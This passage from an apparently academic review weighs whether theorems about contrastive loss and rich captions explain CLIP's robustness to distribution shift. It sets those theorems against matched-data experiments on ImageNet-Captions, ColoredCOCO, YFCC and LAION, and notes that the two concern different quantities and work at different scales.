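The theorems and the experiments also concern different quantities. Theorem 4.4 is about conflict examples, while Fang and colleagues report averages over test sets, and nobody has counted the conflict examples in those sets. ImageNet-V2 imitates the original ImageNet, so most of its cows probably still stand on grass, and sketches often have no background.

Case 1 gives an advantage of 36 points on conflict examples at $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$. If conflict examples make up 5% of a shifted test set and two models are equally accurate on the rest, that advantage would raise average accuracy by only 1.8 points. An effect this small is easy to miss among models that differ by a point or two for other reasons. The null result on ImageNet-Captions therefore rules out a large gain in average robustness, such as CLIP's, but not a reduced dependence on spurious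 backgrounds.

ColoredCOCO (Case 4) matches the theorems' setting more closely, since all of its shifted images are conflict examples and both methods used the same training images. The contrastive models mostly failed along with the supervised ones, but their training captions gave no details about the objects.

Scale is another difference. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 860 times as many pairs as ImageNet-Captions contains, and a model that gets 31.5% of ImageNet right may not behave like one that gets 76% right. Fang and colleagues rely on the finding that training on more of the same data moves a model along its trend line, not above it. Feuer and colleagues warn that lines fitted to weak models may not extend to strong ones when the loss differs. Xue and colleagues expect the contrastive advantage to grow with more data, but the larger dataset in their comparison had only about 300,000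 images (Case 3).

The larger experiments have not shown such growth so far, though few were designed to detect it. Liu and colleagues used 10 million images but fitted classifiers to labels. Nguyen and colleagues used up to 15 million pairs per source but trained no classifiers for comparison. The largest comparison between a prompted CLIP model and a classifier trained on labels from the same collection is the one on YFCC, where the two were almost equally robust.

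### What a proof can say about the cause

Xue and colleagues respond directly to Fang and colleagues. They say they have shown "provably" that diverse images are not the only reason for CLIP's robustness, and that the loss and rich captions are crucial too. Their proof does establish that, for some distributions of images and captions, changing the loss changes the accuracy on conflict examples even though the images stay the same, and no experiment on a single dataset could refute that.

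Fang and colleagues made a different claim, about why particular models did better on particular test sets. A theorem applies to those models only if their data resemble the data in the theorem. Checking this for the first data model would require knowing how much the objects vary along the axis that separates the classes, how strong the background is, how reliably it indicates the class, and how often captions describe the object. Nobody has measured these quantities for CLIP's training set, which OpenAI has not released. The contrastive model gets 69% of conflict examples right with one choice of values and 16% with another, although the proofs are valid for both (Case 4).

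Even if the assumptions held, a proof that a mechanism can produce robustness would not show how much of CLIP's gain came from that mechanism. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and some may have effects too small to notice. The matched-data experiments are more informative on this point because they measure the size of each effect. Adding LAION images produced a gain of about ten points under either loss, while replacing labels with Flickr text and the contrastive loss produced a change of −0.4 points on average.

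Finding no gain with short Flickr captions does not show whether captions that describe every animal in detail would help, and some of the comparisons rest on single training runs. The experiments also do not completely separate the effect of the data from the effect of language, because Fang and colleagues and Feuer and colleagues took the labels for their web-image classifiers from the captions.
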